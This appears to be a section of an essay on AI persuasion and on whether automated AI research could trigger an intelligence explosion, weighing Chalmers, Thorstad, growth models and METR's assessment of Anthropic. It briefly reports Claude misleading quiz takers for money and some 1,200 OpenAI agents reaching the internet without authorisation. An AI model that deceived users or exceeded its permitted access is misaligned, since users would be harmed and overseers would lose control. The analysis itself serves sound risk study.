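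The strongest opponents AI has faced in persuasion so far were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) let them choose the political issues and paid them to prepare. Members of the public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to a debater moved 8.3 points towards the debater's side, and AI moved people 4.6 points further. Coaching helped the debaters slightly, but none of the 275 people tested in the first two studies was reliably better than the AI.

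When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, it lost its advantage and tied exactly with the coached debaters. The debaters had taken 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI had written 294 words almost at once. The AI therefore seems to have won by supplying more information, not by making better use of each sentence. On Chalmers's assumptions, extra speed would not count as extra intelligence. But nobody will slow the AI down outside an experiment, so the claim of a ceiling is wrong if it is about what people can match in text.

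Narayanan and Kapoor's own prediction was narrower and concerned persuading people to act against their interests. Changing one's mind about a policy usually requires no sacrifice. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI could get people to sign real petitions, but signing also requires little of them. Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to testing the prediction in a further study, where AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations to Save the Children. But many people are glad to give to charity, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out about an earlier experiment of this kind. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers did lose money when Claude misled them, but only a little. To settle the narrower prediction, researchers would need cases in which people stood to lose something they cared about.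 No ethics board would approve such an experiment, so the evidence may have to come from records of fraud.

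## What this means for an intelligence explosion

A machine could out-argue every debater in the world and still be useless at building its successor. Chalmers's amplification premise depends on the second skill. It holds that once a machine is more intelligent than any person, superintelligence will soon follow. The reasoning comes from Good's 1965 article:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses people at every intellectual activity.
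2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design a better one than people can.
3. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so the machine it designs is better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer still, so it can design something better again, and so on.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

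If nothing interferes, these steps lead to a series of ever better machines, but they don't determine how much better each one is. Suppose the first machine is 10% better than its maker, the second is 5% better than the first, the third is 2.5% better than the second, and so on. The series never ends, but no machine in it is more than 22% better than the original maker.

### The proportionality thesis

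Chalmers fills this gap with a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the best machine it can design is at least 10% better than the best its maker could design, so the gains compound instead of shrinking. Without the thesis, machines could match people, exceed them and then level off.

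Chalmers's main evidence is Alan Turing. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, but that it allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high through a hundred generations of machines. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing, yet could not have designed a computer.

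Thorstad's second point damages the thesis as a claim about intelligence in general, but it also shows that an explosion needs machines that are good at AI research. Human-level AI, as Genewein and colleagues define it, may not be enough, because it only has to match the median person, who cannot improve a language model. It is also not necessary, because, as Chalmers notes, the process could begin with a system far below people overall if it could design a better one. A machine that fails at things an eight-year-old can do might still be an excellent AI researcher.

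### A model of the feedback

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described what would happen if machines took over the work of making machines faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. If computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and machines as capable as people take over that work, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite. Physical limits would stop the process long before that.

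The example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. A simple growth model drops that assumption. Let E be all the research effort that has ever gone into AI, and let A be the capability of AI systems, measured by how much research they can do in a year. Then

A = E^r

where r describes how well research pays off. When AI systems do all the research, the effort added each year is proportional to A.

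To double E, researchers have to do as much work as everyone before them combined, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. But the AI systems are 2^r times as capable as they were one doubling earlier, so each doubling takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the one before. This ratio is 0.87 if r is 1.2, which means progress accelerates, and 1.23 if r is 0.7, which means it slows down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

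| r | Each doubling of effort takes | Time for ten doublings | Rise in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long as the last | 30 years | 128-fold |
| 1 | As long as the last | 10 years | 1,024-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long as the last | 5.8 years | 4,096-fold |

With r at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years, so the model must break down before then.

The proportionality thesis can be true on one scale of intelligence and false on another. The model avoids this problem because A measures an amount of research, which fixes the scale. On that scale, the thesis corresponds roughly to r being at least 1.

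Even if r is below 1, progress could be very fast for a while. Suppose that each doubling of effort takes four years at the human pace. A company then automates all its research, which gives it a workforce a hundred times as large, so the next doubling takes about two weeks. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, but nine of them fit into the first year. At the old pace, they would have taken 36 years. Capability rises about 80-fold in that year, and then progress gradually slows. People living through it would probably call it an explosion, although the feedback is too weak to sustain it.

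### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues did much of the basic work in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), which Thorstad cites against an intelligence explosion. They found that research productivity in computer chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years only because the industry was putting in 18 times as much research effort by 2014.

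The same figures imply a high value of r. Doubling every two years for 43 years is about a three-million-fold increase. Research effort grew 18-fold over that time, so r has to be about 5 (18⁵ is 1.9 million). Falling research productivity, in Bloom's sense, is therefore compatible with an explosion. The model already includes it, because every doubling takes twice the work of the last. People did the chip research, and better chips did not produce more people, so there was no explosion.

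Other fields look much worse. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole American economy imply an r of about a third. Thorstad also mentions drug research, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars bought more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

AI software seems to fall between these extremes. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that r was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, but above 1 for programs that recognise images. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. Each doubling of effort takes one and a half times as long as the last at the bottom of that range, and a sixth as long at the top.

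Better data might not narrow the range much. AI companies keep their research spending secret, so outsiders have to estimate effort from proxies such as staff numbers or published papers. Computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so an estimate that credits the researchers with all the progress will be too high. But most estimates count only savings in computation and miss improvements that let a model do something new, which would make them too low. Also, r should fall as software approaches the best possible, so a value above 1 today would not guarantee many doublings.

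### Whether computers hold back the researchers

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and automating the researchers does not produce more chips. If research depends equally on labour and computing power, one common assumption is that output is proportional to

√(labour × computing power)

If research output follows the geometric mean of labour and computing power, 10,000 times the labour with the same chips raises output 100-fold. But the two may be much harder to substitute for each other. If output follows their harmonic mean instead, extra labour can at most double it, because the researchers would spend nearly all their time waiting for results.

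This can reverse the conclusion drawn from r. Under the square-root formula with a fixed stock of chips, doubling the capability of the AI researchers raises their output by only 41%. Even if r is 1.2, each doubling of effort then takes 1.32 times as long as the last, so progress slows.

Better software may remove some of the constraint, though. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models like it. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which suggests how far such savings can go. But the savings help less if a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the biggest models, since those keep growing.

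In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how well labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic analysis, labour replaced computing power easily. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two were complements, so a shortage of either would hold back research. The data cover only four companies and cannot show which analysis is right. They also come from a period when no company had anything like the ratio of researchers to chips that full automation would bring.

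More recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported in 2026 that its staff were producing about eight times as much code as before. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, estimated that this means √8, or about 2.8, times as much research per person, if researchers used to spend half their time on code and the square-root assumption holds. If the other half of their work were a strict bottleneck, they could at most double their research by spending all their time on that half, even if code took no time to write. They would then need only twice as much code. Kwa therefore takes the eightfold rise as a sign that no such strict bottleneck exists.

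This assumes that the new code is as useful as the old. A commenter on Kwa's analysis described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him. His figure covers only each researcher's output, so a shortage of chips could still keep the company from improving its models 2.8 times as fast.

The shortage need not last if AI also improves chips. Davidson and colleagues, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), model several kinds of research that make one another more productive. Two feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate alone can then accelerate together. Suppose r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for hardware. Total computing capability is the product of software and hardware, so if effort on both grows together, the r values add up to 1.2, which is enough for acceleration. The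 hardware loop is slower, however, because it requires building factories and power stations.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad objects that ideas get harder to find, and also that an explosion is an extraordinary claim, so its defenders need extraordinary evidence. In an illustration by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Real quantities sometimes grow like this, but not for long. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to the world's population, which had been growing ever faster. The curve became infinite in 2026, but the population is now a little over eight billion.

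This is a good reason to doubt anyone who extends such a curve indefinitely, but an explosion would not have to last long to matter to people. Thorstad disputes the claim that growth will take machines several orders of magnitude beyond people, and he says that weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration. The year with nine doublings would be one of these weaker cases.

Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks has a similar weakness. Bottlenecks limit progress in the same way that indivisible work limits a team of copies. But even if engineers could not speed up a tenth of the process at all, the whole could still become almost ten times faster, producing nearly a decade of progress in a year. Thorstad also expects physical constraints to slow growth. They must at some point, but present machines are so far from the limits of physics that supplies of energy, money and factories matter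 sooner.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only steady gains in performance. He invites his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially.

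Whether progress looks steady or exponential depends partly on the scale. In chess ratings, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steadily rising rating means exponentially rising odds. The length of the tasks that AI can do, measured by how long they take people, is a more useful measure. METR reported in 2025 that the length of the longest software tasks models could complete about half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Neither measure shows how much AI research a system can do, which the growth model depends on.

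Thorstad is right that Chalmers has not shown that the proportionality thesis would hold over many generations of machines. But Thorstad also says it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false, which is too strong a claim when serious estimates of r lie on both sides of 1.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that a mind cannot become much more intelligent by improving only itself. Its abilities depend on its body, its upbringing and the tools around it. A person with an exceptional brain who grew up among wolves would not invent anything. Most of what people know is stored in books, machines and institutions. No single person has designed an intelligence greater than their own. Chollet also pointed out that science already improves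 its own tools, yet its progress seems only steady even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

Much of this is true, but an AI researcher inside a company has far more to draw on than a child raised by wolves, including the company's code, its records of past experiments and most of what people have published. Millions of copies could also form something like the research community that Chollet thinks is mainly responsible for progress. His observation about science resembles Bloom's findings and has the same answer. Better AI would increase the number of AI researchers, whereas scientific progress has not increased the number of scientists in proportion. His emphasis on surroundings is more persuasive for chips and experiments, which copies of a program cannot supply for themselves.

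Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights might let one project improve its AI from a modest level to overwhelming power, perhaps very quickly. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations by many teams. He thought these teams would learn from one another, so no single team would get far ahead, just as no single firm has taken over the economy by making better tools.

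Hanson seems to have been right that AI improves mainly through many small advances. Genewein and colleagues attribute the growth in algorithmic efficiency largely to such advances rather than to a few breakthroughs. This makes a sudden jump from one insight less likely, but progress could still accelerate, because many AI researchers could look for small improvements in parallel. Hanson's view that companies will keep learning from one another is less certain. If each company's AI finds thousands of small improvements and the company keeps them secret, the leader could pull away without any deep insight.

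### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

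METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The public part of the argument relies on Anthropic's adaptation of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

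METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall pace has doubled, that would mean AI alone raised it by about 80%. Other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause.

Outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it describes the important redactions in general terms. But it says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain about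 it. If the removed details would speed up Anthropic's rivals, that also counts against Hanson's expectation that innovations spread easily.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) draws a bolder conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. This is a serious gap, because that analysis is the part of the assessment most relevant to an intelligence explosion.

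Benchmarks may also become less informative when they matter most. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a later METR post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Choosing which experiment to run is also harder to automate than a well-specified task, and the index may measure that ability poorly.

### Feedback or a one-time speed-up

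If AI has made research twice as fast, it may stay twice as fast, as it would after a company bought everyone better computers. If there is feedback, the faster research produces models that speed up research even more. Anthropic has just made as much progress in one year as would have taken about two at the old pace. The next three years will bring another six years' worth if the speed-up is a one-time gain, or 28 years' worth if the pace doubles every year.

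METR's figure cannot distinguish these cases because it compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace since, and both cases can produce the same average over one year. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, when the company introduced its Mythos model, and otherwise no change in pace. Adding unreleased models makes a single jump less plausible and faster progress throughout more plausible, but a steadily faster pace is still different from one that keeps rising.

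There is better evidence that AI's contribution is growing. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The company decides what to delegate, and some of the work may be tasks that no employee would otherwise have done, so the figure probably overstates how much human work AI has replaced. Even so, a rise this steep is hard to explain by a single improvement in tools.

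Automating more of the work would speed up research even if r were low. If AI did its share instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, automating 26% of the work would make research 1.35 times as fast, automating 50% twice as fast, and automating 90% ten times as fast. This acceleration would end once there were no more tasks to automate. What happens afterwards depends on r and the supply of chips. The evidence from 2026 therefore supports the first half of the feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, but it does not show whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

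Ajeya Cotra (2026), who produced the evolution anchor and now works at METR, considers the stronger possibility in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Nobody outside the company has the data to test whether it does compound.

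She also thinks that Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

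### The September warning and the option to stop

In a paper published on 28 September 2026 and summarised on the GovAI page, more than twenty researchers argue that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They include the neural-network pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They say that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. They think preliminary evidence suggests that this could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

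*The window for action may close* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026) reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In some of its tentative extrapolations, AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

The authors wrote in a personal capacity, and because they include scientists from both companies, some of them know the unpublished evidence. But much of the published evidence comes from companies with an interest in how capable their products appear. In any case, the paper's central claim is conditional. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is similarly cautious. It says that AI is speeding up the company's research but cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that reaching that point is "not inevitable".

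The paper proposes that governments require companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their models improve and how they divide their research spending. These are most of the figures needed to estimate r. The paper also proposes a limit on how fast capabilities can grow, and the option to shut down dangerous experiments.

Chalmers thought in 2010 that if anything prevented an explosion, it would most likely be a decision of this kind, by people or by the machines themselves, rather than diminishing returns. In one small example that Stan reports, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after about 1,200 of its internal agents reached the internet without authorisation. But Chalmers also described a discussion at the West Point military academy, where cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not block such research, because another country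 might then get there first. The September paper therefore recommends developing ways to verify international agreements before anyone needs them, so that a country that slowed down could check that its rivals had too.
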